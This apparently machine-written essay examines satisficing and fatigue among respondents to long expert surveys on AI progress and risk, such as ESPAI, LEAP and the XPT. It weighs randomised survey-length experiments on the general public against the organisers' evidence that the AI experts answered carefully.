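# Respondent fatigue and low-effort answering in long expert surveys on technology risk

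## What satisficing is and what expert surveys ask of people

Expert elicitation means asking specialists for judgements, usually probabilities or dates, where data are lacking. Many published forecasts of when AI will match human abilities, and of how much harm it might do, come from questionnaires given to experts. One of the best-known of these surveys is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2023 edition, whose 2,778 respondents had published at leading AI venues.

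In the central task, researchers read a description of something a machine might do, such as fold laundry as well and as fast as the median employee of a clothing shop. Half of them wrote down in how many years they expected a 10% chance that this would be feasible, then a 50% chance, then a 90% chance. The other half saw a set of years (usually 10, 20 and 50 from now) and filled in the probabilities. Both groups then did the same for the next milestone.

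Everyone was asked to forecast the timing of four tasks from a list of 39. Most people also forecast something broader, such as high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A smaller group forecast the automation of four named occupations and a fifth of their own choosing, then the full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which the same is true of every occupation. Grace and colleagues report that 2,752 people answered 17,793 milestone questions, or about six and a half each. Each question required three numbers, so the average person gave about nineteen, in addition to answering questions on other topics such as extinction and safety research.

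A respondent might answer well about the first milestone and less well about the sixth. Another might answer badly from the start because the question is hard and time is short. These are different problems, and the psychology of survey answering helps distinguish them.

### The steps of an answer

In *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988) described answering an attitude question as a four-stage process. Krosnick's (1999) review of the field, *Survey Research*, reports wide agreement on much the same sequence: people interpret the question, search their memory for relevant information, combine it into a judgement, and translate that judgement into one of the answers on offer.

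To interpret the laundry question, the researcher has to notice that Grace and colleagues call something "feasible" when one of the best-resourced labs could build it in less than a year if it chose to, even if it is not on sale. Next she recalls what she can: robot demonstrations, the pace of recent work, how long similar problems took. Then she has to turn all this into a judgement, which is harder in ESPAI than in an ordinary opinion question because she needs a rough spread of dates rather than a single best guess. Last, she reads three points off that spread and types them in.

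Krosnick calls it optimizing when a person carries out every step of answering a question thoroughly and without bias. People may do so for the intellectual challenge, out of altruism, or because they hope to help governments make better decisions. But some people will have satisfied these motives after a few questions, with more still to answer.

### Weak and strong satisficing

Satisficing means giving an answer that is good enough, to save the effort of working out the best one. Krosnick took the word from Herbert Simon, who had used it for decisions in general, and set out a theory of satisficing in surveys in *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (1991).

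In weak satisficing the respondent still goes through all four steps, but hastily. Our researcher remembers one video of a robot with a towel, thinks "ten years or so", and writes 5, 10 and 20. In strong satisficing she skips recall and judgement. She glances at the question, sees that the answer should be three rising numbers, and writes down any that fit. Krosnick's examples of such shortcuts include taking a cue from the wording, choosing a safe answer such as the midpoint of a scale, and picking at random. Optimizing and strong satisficing are the ends of a continuum, and most hurried answering falls somewhere in between.

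A weakly satisficed forecast is noisier than it could have been and leans on whatever came to mind first, but it still carries some information about what the researcher believes about laundry robots, while a strongly satisficed one carries none. A survey's careless share is the fraction of its answers that carry no information about the respondent's belief. Answers of 5, 10 and 20 could come from either kind of satisficing or from an hour of careful thought, and nobody can tell which from the numbers alone.

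Krosnick names three conditions that make satisficing more likely:

- **Difficulty.** The question is hard to interpret, the information is hard to retrieve or combine, or something distracts the respondent.
- **Low ability.** The respondent is not adept at complex mental operations, has little practice in thinking about the topic, or has no ready-made judgement on it.
- **Low motivation.** The respondent does not enjoy thinking, does not care about the topic, doubts that the survey will do any good, or is tired.

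Fatigue, then, is one item in a list under one of three headings. A rested person can satisfice for all the other reasons.

A fair amount of the evidence for the theory comes from the order of answer options. Krosnick's review finds that when people read a list of options and the order affects their answers, it always favours the options near the top, as one would expect if some people stop at the first reasonable one. Order effects are also stronger among people with weaker cognitive skills. The evidence that low motivation strengthens them is less consistent. One study from 1927 found stronger order effects as respondents tired, but a later one on rating scales found them no stronger towards the end of a questionnaire, and Krosnick's work with Howard Schuman found them no stronger among people who thought the topic unimportant.

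Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *Satisficing*, found the same pattern with a different measure in the 1980 General Social Survey, a face-to-face survey of American adults. About a third of the 1,468 respondents rated how important it is for a child to have each of thirteen qualities, such as honesty, good manners and self-control. Almost 10% gave all thirteen the same rating, and another 10.9% gave the same rating to all but one or two. Better-educated people did less of this straightlining (the correlation between education and the spread of a person's ratings was 0.25). But parents, who presumably care more about the qualities of children, spread their ratings no more than people without children did.

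Some of those people may sincerely think that all thirteen qualities are extremely important. Still, as Krosnick and Alwin removed the people who differentiated least among the qualities, the correlation between valuing self-direction in children and valuing conformity went from −0.12 to as far as −0.47, close to what earlier researchers had found by making people rank the qualities. So low effort can change a substantive conclusion, at least for correlations in the general public. The evidence so far that difficulty and ability contribute to low-effort answering looks solid, while the evidence for motivation, which tiredness would affect, looks weaker. Experiments that vary the length of a questionnaire test tiredness more directly.

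### Fatigue, satisficing, anchoring and nonresponse

Survey answers can be inaccurate for several reasons, which need different remedies. A shorter questionnaire might reduce fatigue, but it will not fix a misleading example in the first question.

**Fatigue** is a fall in effort or attention as a questionnaire, or a series of questionnaires, goes on. It shows up when the same question gets quicker, flatter or more careless answers late in the sequence than early. To detect it, a survey designer has to randomize the question order, since otherwise the late questions may simply be harder. Practice can have the opposite effect, because a researcher who reaches her fourth milestone has already worked out what "feasible" means. Krosnick cites a study in which earlier questions on the same topic made an order effect disappear, presumably because respondents by then had the relevant knowledge at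 hand.

**Satisficing** means answering with low effort at any point in a survey, including the first question. Its classic signs are straightlining, a preference for the top option and implausibly short answering times. In a survey like ESPAI, straightlining would appear as the same three numbers under every milestone. Contradictory answers may also be a sign, such as a 40% chance that a task is feasible within ten years and a 20% chance within twenty. Grace and colleagues discarded such answers, but a conscientious person who misread the question could also give them, and weak satisficing often leaves no visible sign.

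**Anchoring** is the pull of a number seen or given earlier on a later estimate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists it among the limitations of expert surveys, together with framing effects and selection bias. Even careful respondents can anchor, because anyone estimating an unfamiliar quantity has to start somewhere, and a number on the page is a natural place. In ESPAI, the possible anchors are the 10, 20 and 50 years printed in half of the questionnaires and, for everyone, their own answers to the previous milestone. One person's anchored answers can look sensible and coherent, so the effect only shows when the designer gives different numbers to random groups and compares the results. The nearest example in this field comes from the general public. Grace and colleagues recount that college graduates gave far lower estimates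 of existential risk from AI after seeing example odds of other unlikely events. Anchoring may not be the whole explanation, since the examples could also have taught people how to express a very small probability. In the older literature, Krosnick and Alwin use "anchoring point" to mean the scale point that a satisficing respondent picks and then repeats, which is straightlining rather than anchoring in the sense used here.

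**Nonresponse** includes item nonresponse, which is skipping a question, and breakoff, which is leaving the survey before its end. Blanks are easy to count but hard to interpret, because a person who skips a question she cannot answer may be more scrupulous than one who makes up a number. Breakoff can also hide fatigue. If the most tired respondents leave halfway, the later answers come from people who still had energy, so answer quality can seem to hold up.

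### Why experts are an unusual case

Some of Krosnick's conditions make an AI researcher less likely to satisfice, and others make her more likely to. She is good at complex mental operations and comfortable with probabilities, and she probably cares about the subject. But she is busy, and the task is about as difficult as survey questions get. Grace and colleagues concede that there are "no established methods" for making such judgements well.

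Ability in Krosnick's sense also includes practice in thinking about the topic and having a judgement ready, and the experts seem weaker on these. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI or something similar would arrive. Grace and colleagues mention this figure to show that enthusiasts with an agenda did not dominate the survey, which seems right. But it also suggests that many respondents were working out a date for the first time. Zaller and Feldman (1992) argued that most of the public answers questions about politics this way, from whatever ideas are at the top of their heads. Their evidence is not about scientists, but a researcher can know how to train a neural network without having a view on when machines will outperform surgeons.

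The other peculiarity is that researchers can't check the answers. Official records show whether someone voted, but no record gives the year of HLMI, and the experts disagree so widely that an odd answer is weak evidence of carelessness. Some ESPAI respondents wrote "never" or "infinity" where the form wanted a number of years, and Grace and colleagues rightly kept those answers, coding them as 100 million years. Even straightlining is ambiguous, because a researcher who thinks one breakthrough would make every task feasible might sincerely give four tasks the same dates.

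So the theory does not settle in advance whether experts satisfice more or less than other people. My own reading would be

 that weak satisficing is the likelier failing, since people who can do the task and have some interest in it have little reason to type arbitrary numbers, but may well stop at the first date that seems reasonable.

### How much time the AI elicitations take

Two elicitations besides ESPAI come up often in this debate. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since 2025, sends a panel of experts new forecasting questions about once a month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought together 169 specialists and superforecasters (people who were among the most accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments) from June to October 2022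 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*).

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the discussion phase of the XPT lasted four months. The hours per person come from a secondary source, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

| Elicitation | What it involves | Time per person |
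|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2023 | Six or seven milestones on average, three numbers each, plus other questions | Median 16 minutes, as Grace and colleagues estimate |
| LEAP | Five or six questions per survey, with written reasons | Median 44 minutes per survey for experts |
| XPT | 59 questions, with group debate | Typically dozens of hours over several months |

The ESPAI figure is an estimate, while the LEAP figure comes from a timer that stops whenever the respondent leaves the survey page, even to look something up. Murphy and colleagues therefore treat 44 minutes as a likely lower bound.

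Dividing survey time by the number of questions shows roughly how long respondents can spend on each one. If ESPAI respondents had spent all sixteen minutes on milestones, they would have had about two and a half minutes for each. LEAP experts spend seven to nine minutes on a question, but they also have to write out their reasons and often forecast for several dates. Spending 24 hours on the XPT would allow about 24 minutes per question, including debate.

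By these standards ESPAI is a short survey. If its answers are poor, the cause is more likely to be that people answered hard, unfamiliar questions quickly than that they got tired over sixteen minutes. LEAP and the XPT give people longer to think, but ask them to answer repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* records that LEAP had reached its eighth wave by June 2026, and eight surveys at 44 minutes each add up to nearly six hours. LEAP respondents would be more likely to tire over months of surveys than between the first and sixth questions of a single one.

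## The case that long questionnaires degrade answers

People tend to put less effort into answering a question at the end of a long questionnaire than the same question at the start. Randomised experiments have shown this in web surveys, telephone surveys and interviews lasting hours. These experiments studied the general public rather than experts, and the size of the effect varies a lot with the kind of answer required.

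### How experiments isolate position

Researchers separate the effect of fatigue from the effect of a question's content by randomly assigning respondents to get the same question either early or late in the survey.

Suppose a survey has twenty blocks of questions, one of which asks people to describe their working day. A randomly chosen half of the respondents get that block second, and the rest get it eighteenth. The first group writes an average of 90 characters and the second writes 60. Since the question is the same and random assignment makes the groups alike, the difference must come from something that happened in between. Survey researchers call this difference a position effect.

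Late questions differ from early ones mostly in the time and effort respondents have already spent, but respondents have also seen other questions, which may have brought particular ideas to mind. Shuffling all the blocks removes most of this second effect, since no single topic then always comes first.

Breakoff is harder to deal with, since it can hide fatigue even when the order is random. This matters most on the web. *Dropouts on the Web* (Galesic, 2006) puts the average breakoff rate at about 30% for web surveys open to anyone and 15% for those sent to a list of people, compared with usually less than 5% for telephone or face-to-face interviews.

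Some experiments instead randomise how long people expect the survey to take. This is a good way to learn who agrees to take part, but it is less useful for studying how they answer once they start.

### A web survey with shuffled blocks

In *Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality*, Galesic and Bosnjak (2009) randomly varied the announced length of a survey (10, 20 or 30 minutes) and shuffled the blocks of questions. The survey was open to anyone online in Croatia. According to *Surely Shorter is Better?* (2025), 75% of people started the survey when they expected it to take 10 minutes, 65% when they expected 20 and 62% when they expected 30.

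Galesic and Bosnjak then compared answers to the same questions in early and late positions. When the questions came late, respondents answered faster, wrote shorter open-ended answers, and gave more uniform ratings in grids. Galesic and Bosnjak had also predicted that respondents would skip more questions towards the end. Revilla and Höhne (2020) cite the survey as evidence that they do, but *Data Quality in Telephone Surveys and the Effect of Questionnaire Length* (Roberts, Eva and colleagues, 2010) describes that effect as weak.

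Faster answers later in a questionnaire are weak evidence of falling effort, because people also get faster with practice. Shorter written answers and more uniform ratings in grid questions are better evidence, because practice explains them less convincingly.

Galesic's earlier paper seems to describe the same survey and gives more detail on who got tired. The survey gave 958 unemployed people about 180 questions in twenty blocks, all but the first in random order. About 42% left before the end, mostly early on, with about 30% gone after roughly ten minutes, however long they expected the survey to take. In the 10-minute group, 28% completed all twenty blocks, although a message after the fifth had told them they could stop.

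Respondents who quit the survey had usually begun to answer less fully beforehand. They answered 94% of the questions in their earlier blocks but 89% in the last block before quitting, and their open-ended answers shrank from about 95 characters to 49.

Galesic also asked people after every block how interesting and how burdensome it had been, on seven-point scales. Reported burden rose by 0.009 points per block, or less than 0.2 points over the whole questionnaire. Interest rose slightly, by about 0.03 points per block. Question type mattered more, as each open-ended question in a block lowered interest by 0.19 points. The typical respondent therefore did not report feeling much more burdened as the survey went on, but a minority did badly, and many of them quit the survey.

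The lower quality did not change the survey's conclusions much. Galesic compared the answers of respondents who quit the survey with those of respondents who stayed, using 173 closed questions. In the 10- and 20-minute groups, the answers differed significantly on about 5% of the questions, which is what chance alone would produce. In the 30-minute group they differed on 8.4%, but the difference disappeared after adjusting for characteristics such as age and education. Even a lot of careless answering can leave averages mostly unchanged if the errors do not lean in one direction.

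### A telephone experiment in four countries

Roberts and colleagues randomly assigned people in Germany, Hungary, Poland and Switzerland to a telephone version of the European Social Survey lasting about 60, 45 or 30 minutes. Everyone answered the same 46 questions on wellbeing, which came after 141 other questions in the longest version (422 people), 86 in the middle one (257 people) and 36 in the shortest (266 people).

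Roberts and colleagues gave each habit that might indicate satisficing a score from 0 to 1, with a higher score meaning that people did it more often.

| Habit | After 141 questions | After 86 | After 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the first point on numeric scales | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Choosing the last point on numeric scales | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Choosing the first option on labelled scales | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
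| Choosing the last option on labelled scales | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Choosing the midpoint | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Agreeing with statements | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Repeating one answer within a set | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.45 |

People who had already answered many questions chose the ends of the scales more often. On numeric scales, the gap between the longest and shortest versions stayed at about 0.04 after adjusting for country, age, health, political activity and other factors. But straightlining, probably the best-known sign of satisficing, did not change. Agreeing and choosing the midpoint, which some researchers also count as satisficing, were more common in the shortest version.

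But the comparison with the shortest version has a serious flaw. People in that group had already done one 30-minute interview and answered the wellbeing questions in a second. Only some people agree to a second interview, and those who did were older than the longest group (51 against 48 on average) and less healthy (53% reported good health, against 67%). Roberts and colleagues suggest that a second conversation may also make people more polite, which could explain why this group agreed more often.

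The two longer versions are easier to compare because both groups answered in a single sitting. They differed by a module of 55 questions about the timing of life events, which had little effect. People who answered it used the ends of numeric scales slightly more, but none of the other habits in the table differed significantly. If 55 extra questions have so little effect on closed ratings, fatigue is unlikely to ruin a survey with six or seven milestones.

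### Interviews that last for hours

The largest effects come from household surveys in poor countries, where one interview may take a whole morning. In *Exhaustive or Exhausting?*, Jeong, Aggarwal and colleagues (2022) interviewed about 5,600 respondents in rural Liberia and Malawi for an average of about two and a half hours each. They grouped the middle sections of the questionnaire into three modules and gave each respondent one of the six possible orders.

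The researchers used the interview's random order as an instrument, a statistical technique which here keeps only the part of the delay in reaching the food questions that the shuffling caused. Directly comparing people who reached those questions after 80 minutes with people who reached them after 110 could mislead, because slow interviews are often with households that have more crops to report, and such households may also eat differently.

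Some questions asked people to list things unaided, such as the gifts of money they had made in the past month. Where there was a significant effect, an extra hour of interview reduced the number of items listed by 26% to 64%. Other questions asked about each item on a fixed list, such as 35 foods. The effects on these were smaller. People were 10% to 19% less likely to report an item, and five of the nine lists showed no clear change. Reported spending on food fell by 25% per extra hour.

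These figures are rates per hour, but the shuffling moved a question by at most half an hour, so the loss in food spending that the experiment could produce was closer to 12%.

Jeong and colleagues ran the same kind of test in follow-up telephone surveys of 780 people, which lasted 30 to 40 minutes. The chance of reporting a food item fell at a rate of about 50% per hour. Changing the order moved the spending section by only about eleven minutes, so the chance was roughly 9% lower in the latest position than in the earliest. This is probably the most worrying sign that a survey need not be very long to tire people, because these surveys were not much longer than the typical AI questionnaire.

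Other experiments found similar losses. Ambler, Herskowitz and Maredia (2021), in *Are we done yet?*, randomised the order in which respondents in rural Ghana reported on the work of each member of their household. Each step down the list reduced the number of activities reported for that person by 2.2%, and about one activity in twelve went unreported across the whole survey. Jeong and colleagues also cite a phone survey in Ethiopia in which asking about diet 15 minutes later reduced the variety of foods reported by 8% to 17%. But they mention one clear exception, in which Laajaj and Macours shuffled the order of tests of cognitive, non-cognitive and technical skills among farmers in western Kenya and found that the time already spent made no difference.

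One possible explanation for losses this large is that respondents learn that "yes" brings follow-up questions and "no" does not. But the people in the telephone surveys had already been through at least seven or so rounds before the shuffling began. If they were avoiding follow-ups on purpose, they could have done so from the first question, and position would have made no difference. The effect of position therefore suggests mental tiredness. On the other hand, people under-reported memorable things as well as forgettable ones, which looks more like deliberate skipping. Jeong and colleagues conclude that both may contribute. They also note that interviewers tire at the same time as respondents, and their design cannot separate the two effects.

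Only part of this applies to AI forecasting. In ESPAI, every date for laundry robots takes the same three numbers to express, so an AI researcher cannot shorten the survey by choosing a particular date, and the incentive to say "no" is missing. But searching one's memory takes effort in both cases. A tired forecaster might well think of two relevant considerations where a fresh one would have thought of five, and the forecast would still look normal.

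### Measuring straightlining and finding where it starts

The simplest measure of straightlining is the longest run of identical answers, which survey researchers call the longstring index. To compute it, one goes through a person's answers in order and counts the longest stretch in which the answer never changes. Here are three invented people who rated ten statements from 1 to 5:

| Respondent | Answers in order | Longest run |
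|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4, 2, 5, 4, 1, 3, 4, 2, 2, 5 | 2 |
| Ben | 4, 2, 5, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 7 |
| Carl | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 |

Ben seems to have given up after the third statement, while Ana looks fine. Carl is almost certainly not reading the questions, but he gets the best score of the three because the measure detects only one kind of carelessness. Long runs of the same answer are most suspicious when the questionnaire mixes positive and negative statements, since few people sincerely agree both that they feel good about themselves and that they are failures.

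In *Using the Theory of Satisficing to Evaluate the Quality of Survey Data*, Barge and Gehlbach (2012) counted respondents as straightlining only if they gave the same answer to every question in a set. They also measured skipping, rushing and leaving early. Of 20,952 university students in Lithuania, 61% showed at least one of the four behaviours, though leaving a single question blank was enough to count. The survey took only eight to ten minutes, so length can hardly be the main cause.

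To show that long questionnaires degrade answers, researchers need evidence that people answer carefully at first and less carefully later. In *When Respondents Don't Care Anymore*, Welz and Alfons (2023) call such people partially careless and cite several studies, including Nathan Bowling and colleagues (2021), as evidence that many careless respondents begin attentively. They also propose a method for estimating the question at which each person stops paying attention, if they ever do.

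The method follows two signals through the questionnaire. One is an extension of the longest run that also picks up repeated patterns, so it would catch Carl. The other comes from a small neural network that learns to compress everyone's answers and then rebuild them. Attentive answers hang together (someone who enjoys parties usually also likes meeting people), so the network can rebuild them fairly well. It rebuilds random answers badly. For each answer the error is

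error = ((actual answer − rebuilt answer) / (number of options − 1))²

If a person ticks 5 on a five-point scale where the network predicted 2, the error is (3/4)², or about 0.56. If the network predicted 4, the error is about 0.06. The analyst then uses a statistical test to check for a point after which the errors or the repetitions jump and stay high. The analyst can keep the answers before that point and treat the rest as missing, instead of discarding all of the person's answers.

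Checking for long runs of identical answers works in simulations with hundreds of rating-scale questions. It would be of little use for the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), where most people answer only six or seven milestone questions and even someone who gave the same answer every time could not produce a long run.

*Insufficient Effort Responding to Psychological Assessments* (2025), a guide from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), suggests that 5% to 15% of survey responses may show notable low effort, and that far more people are careless for part of a survey. Welz and Alfons warn that even 5% can cause problems. Both sources are mainly about psychological questionnaires, which usually aim to find correlations between traits. A few random answers may distort a median forecast more or less than they would a correlation, depending on what those answers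 look like.

### Experiments that find little decline

Most of the experiments so far measured effort by how much people wrote, how many things they listed, or whether they varied their ratings. Bowling, Gibson and DeSimone (2022) tested accuracy more directly in *Stop With the Questions Already!* In two experiments, with 244 and 461 participants, they randomly placed a block of personality and behaviour scales at either the start or the end of a questionnaire with more than 300 items. Each participant also recruited someone who knew them well, usually a romantic partner in the second experiment, to describe the participant independently.

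If people had stopped paying attention by the end, their self-descriptions should have matched their partners' descriptions of them less well. But in both experiments, the scales performed about equally well in either position. This is the best evidence against the fatigue view, especially because Bowling also led the work that Welz and Alfons cite on people becoming more careless during a questionnaire.

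The two findings can both be true. Suppose self-descriptions and partners' descriptions normally correlate at 0.5, and an extra 10% of people answer the late scales at random. If the random answers have about the same average and spread as the others, the correlation falls to 0.45. With about 230 people in each half of the larger experiment, the margin of error on the difference between two such correlations is around 0.14. A comparison on one scale could therefore easily miss that drop, although looking at several scales together would help. The experiments make a collapse in quality very unlikely, but they don't rule out a modest rise in the share of careless respondents.

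Answer quality also seems to hold up well when people make repeated choices. In a conjoint experiment, people repeatedly choose between two invented options, such as candidates who differ in age, party and experience. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2018), in *The Number of Choice Tasks and Survey Satisficing in Conjoint Experiments*, gave online respondents up to 30 such choices and found that satisficing increased only a little. Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012), in *Not Bored Yet*, examined several stated-choice surveys, a similar format popular in transport research, and found no clear rise in random error from earlier to later choices.

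Participation does not seem very sensitive to length, at least over a moderate range. *Surely Shorter is Better?* describes a 2021 experiment in Austria that compared a questionnaire of about 50 minutes with one of about 35. The shorter version got only a slightly higher response rate.

The pattern in these experiments makes some sense if losses grow with how much respondents have to supply from memory. A choice task puts everything they need on the page, and a personality item asks about something they know well. The losses are largest when respondents list last month's gifts or describe a working day, which means recalling a lot of detail. Closed ratings on the telephone, where respondents have to keep the options in mind while the interviewer reads them out, fall somewhere in between.

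ESPAI's milestone questions repeat a format, as the choice tasks do, but a researcher has to search her memory again for each one, because what she remembered about laundry robots won't help her much with surgeons. This repeated searching seems to matter more for the quality of a forecast than the repeated format, since a respondent who has mastered the format can still run out of patience for thinking about the substance.

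### What carries over to experts

No published experiment seems to have randomised the length of a survey of AI experts, or the position of its questions, to measure fatigue. Any claim about whether these experts tire is therefore an extrapolation from studies of other people.

Some of the evidence comes from people very unlike the experts who answer technology risk surveys. The respondents in Liberia and Malawi had 4.2 years of schooling on average, and an interviewer was asking them about their household's food for a third consecutive hour. Nobody should apply their percentages to machine learning researchers. Even when respondents are more similar to experts, researchers sometimes exclude experts on purpose. *Beyond Literacy* (2026) describes a survey that excluded anyone with a PhD. It took about an hour and tested how well 1,083 people interpret charts, shuffling the order of the charts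 and using each person's progress through the survey as a proxy for fatigue.

Education gives some reason for optimism. In the telephone experiment, each additional year of education was associated with a straightlining score about 0.007 lower, regardless of questionnaire length. Seven more years would mean a difference of 0.05 on an average of 0.45, which is small but larger than the effect of questionnaire length. This fits Krosnick and Alwin's earlier finding that better-educated people spread their ratings more, but it is a correlation among ordinary Europeans and concerns ratings rather than probabilities.

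Ability does not give experts more time, and it is unclear whether education protects people against fatigue or just makes them better at answering surveys in general. In the experiments, open-ended answers get shorter before closed ones deteriorate. If experts do tire, the written reasons in a survey like LEAP should therefore become shorter and more generic before the probabilities become careless. ESPAI mostly asks for numbers, so the most likely effect there is that respondents think slightly less thoroughly about the later milestones.

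## The case that surveyed AI experts answer with care

Grace (2025), who has led ESPAI since its first edition in 2016, defends its quality in *FAQ*. She thinks misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey, and that its methods are substantially stronger than is typical for surveys of AI researchers. Her evidence comes from AI experts, so it is more relevant than the experiments on the general public, but it is less direct because ESPAI was not designed to measure effort.

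### The organisers' defence

Grace and colleagues report that 2,778 people answered at least one question in the 2023 survey and 2,650 of them (95%) finished it. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, excluding demographic questions, free-text questions and follow-ups that depended on an earlier answer. People most often skipped a question about how many years it would take to automate the job of AI researcher, which 90% still answered. Many questions have only a few hundred answers because ESPAI gives most questions to a random subset of people, though some readers have assumed that respondents skipped a lot more questions than they did.

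The organisers also tried to make the questions easy to answer properly. They had test respondents think aloud while taking the survey to learn how people interpreted the questions, and they gave each respondent only one question format.

Grace mainly uses the completion figures to argue against the idea that people who dismiss AI risk quit the survey, leaving the more worried respondents, and the figures support that argument well. She calculates that the median answers on extinction would still be 5% even if the people who quit or skipped questions had all been the least worried.

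She makes a similar argument about people who had hardly thought about the subject. Respondents reported how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The two lowest options were "very little", for people who couldn't remember thinking about it, and "a little", for people who had come across it in conversation a few times. Respondents who chose one of these gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, the same as the whole group. Someone who has barely thought about a topic is unlikely to take a survey because of it, so the 5% can't come just from enthusiasts.

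This is a good argument about who took part, but a weaker one about how carefully they answered. A person who had never considered the question had to form a view within a minute or two, and 5% could be a real judgement or the first small round number that came to mind. A related worry is that people write 5% when they mean something far smaller. Grace responds that anyone who meant 0.0001% and wanted a whole number would more naturally enter 0 or 1. That seems right, but a person can mean 5% without having thought about it for long.

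People who had thought more about the subject had a somewhat higher median, 9%. Grace and colleagues say they can't tell whether more thinking leads to higher estimates or worried people think about it more. In one of their tables, 71% of the 1,113 people who had thought a lot gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance. That figure is almost certainly a mistake, because another table gives a median of 5% for people who had thought more, and only 38% of all respondents went as high as 10%. For both the 71% and the 38% to be true, almost nobody who had given the matter "a moderate amount" of thought could have gone that high.

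### What finishing shows

A persistent respondent can finish a survey without giving it much attention. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the survey software marked a response as finished, apparently when the person saw the last question. Someone could reach that question by typing 10, 20 and 50 under every milestone. The organisers also gave people a good reason to finish by offering everyone $50 for about 16 minutes' work, or close to $190 an hour.

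Respondents could skip every question but one. Anyone who only wanted to get through the survey could have left the boxes blank, which is easier than making up three numbers, but few people did. This is probably the best evidence in the completion figures that respondents answered with care, though some may have felt that taking $50 obliged them to write something.

The 95% also excludes 492 people who opened the survey and answered nothing. Grace notes that they could have seen at most three pages, because they could not go further without answering the one compulsory question. Excluding them is a reasonable convention, but it means the most reluctant people were not counted as respondents. Of everyone who opened the survey, 81% finished it.

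In 2022 the questions were nearly identical, but only 536 of 738 respondents (73%) finished. Grace and colleagues do not explain the difference, although AI Impacts mentions some changes to the order and flow of the questions. Galesic put the average breakoff rate at 15% for web surveys sent to a list of people. ESPAI's rate was much higher than that in 2022 and much lower in 2023. AI researchers probably did not become that much more conscientious between the two surveys. Completion probably depends a lot on how the organisers run the survey, so it is a poor measure of how careful the respondents are.

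The reassurance about drop-out does not apply to 2022 either. If the 27% who dropped out had been the least worried, the true median would be at about the 32nd percentile of the remaining answers. This assumption is very pessimistic, but it shows how much Grace's argument depends on the 95% figure.

### A similar survey without payment

For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed AI researchers in the summer of 2024 without paying them. They invited 99,516 authors of AI papers. Of the 7,595 who started the survey, 5,318 (70%) completed it, about the same share as in ESPAI 2022. After removing people who had not ticked "yes" on the consent form, the researchers analysed 4,260 responses.

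Grace thinks this survey was worse than ESPAI in most relevant ways, and compares its response rate of 4% with ESPAI's 15%. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6% for it. The figures differ because 7.6% is the share who started, while 4% seems to be the share whose answers the researchers used. Since ESPAI's 15% includes anyone who answered at least one question, 7.6% is the fairer comparison, and ESPAI's rate is still about twice as high. The gap is wider if we count only people who finished, at 14% against 5%.

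A higher response rate makes a sample more representative, but it doesn't make respondents answer more carefully. The unpaid survey does have one encouraging sign of effort. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked what one thing most worried respondents about AI, 3,718 of the 4,260 (87%) wrote an answer in their own words, some of them several sentences long. In the experiments on the general public, written answers were among the first to get worse as people tired. But this question was numbered 2.2, so respondents probably reached it before they tired.

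Only 3% of those answers were about existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues see this as a corrective to the attention such risks get, and they argue that ESPAI's focus on prediction undermines its findings. But the low share need not mean that anyone answered ESPAI carelessly, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about fraud or misinformation, which are already happening.

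### Impossible answers

The best published evidence of carelessness in ESPAI is the answers that Grace and colleagues excluded, especially impossible ones in which the probability of a milestone fell over time. In 2023, 206 of 2,752 people (7.5%) gave at least one impossible answer, as did 38 of 711 (5.3%) in 2022.

| Reason for removing a milestone answer | 2023 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities fell over time | 555 | 92 |
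| Probabilities added up to 100, and the person had given falling ones elsewhere | 117 | 27 |
| No numeric probability | 21 | 6 |
| No numeric year | 95 | 15 |
| Incomplete | 568 | 79 |
| Total, if no answer is counted twice | 1,356 of 17,793 (7.6%) | 219 of 5,218 (4.2%) |

Impossible answers alone made up 3.1% of the total in 2023 and 1.8% in 2022.

Some of these people probably misread the question. Suppose someone writes 50% for ten years, 30% for twenty and 20% for fifty. The numbers fall, but they add up to 100, so she may have been paying full attention and thought she was dividing the chance between three periods. Grace and colleagues suspected a continuing misunderstanding of this kind in people whose probabilities fell for one milestone and added up to 100 for another.

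Their paper gives inconsistent figures for how common this was. In one passage, 206 people gave falling probabilities, and 67 of them also gave answers adding up to 100. In another, the figures are 196 and 7. The second discrepancy matters because 67 would mean that about a third of the people with impossible answers show clear signs of having misread the question, while 7 would mean that hardly any do.

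The errors are also concentrated among relatively few respondents. The 206 people who made them gave 555 impossible answers, or about 2.7 each, although most respondents got only five milestone questions and the rest got ten. If everyone had had the same 3.1% chance of an error on each milestone, about 500 people would have made at least one, and most of them would have made only one. So the errors seem more likely to come from a small group who misunderstood the format or never tried very hard than from a large group who were slightly careless. A few people giving up halfway through could also explain the pattern, but gradual tiredness across the whole sample fits it badly.

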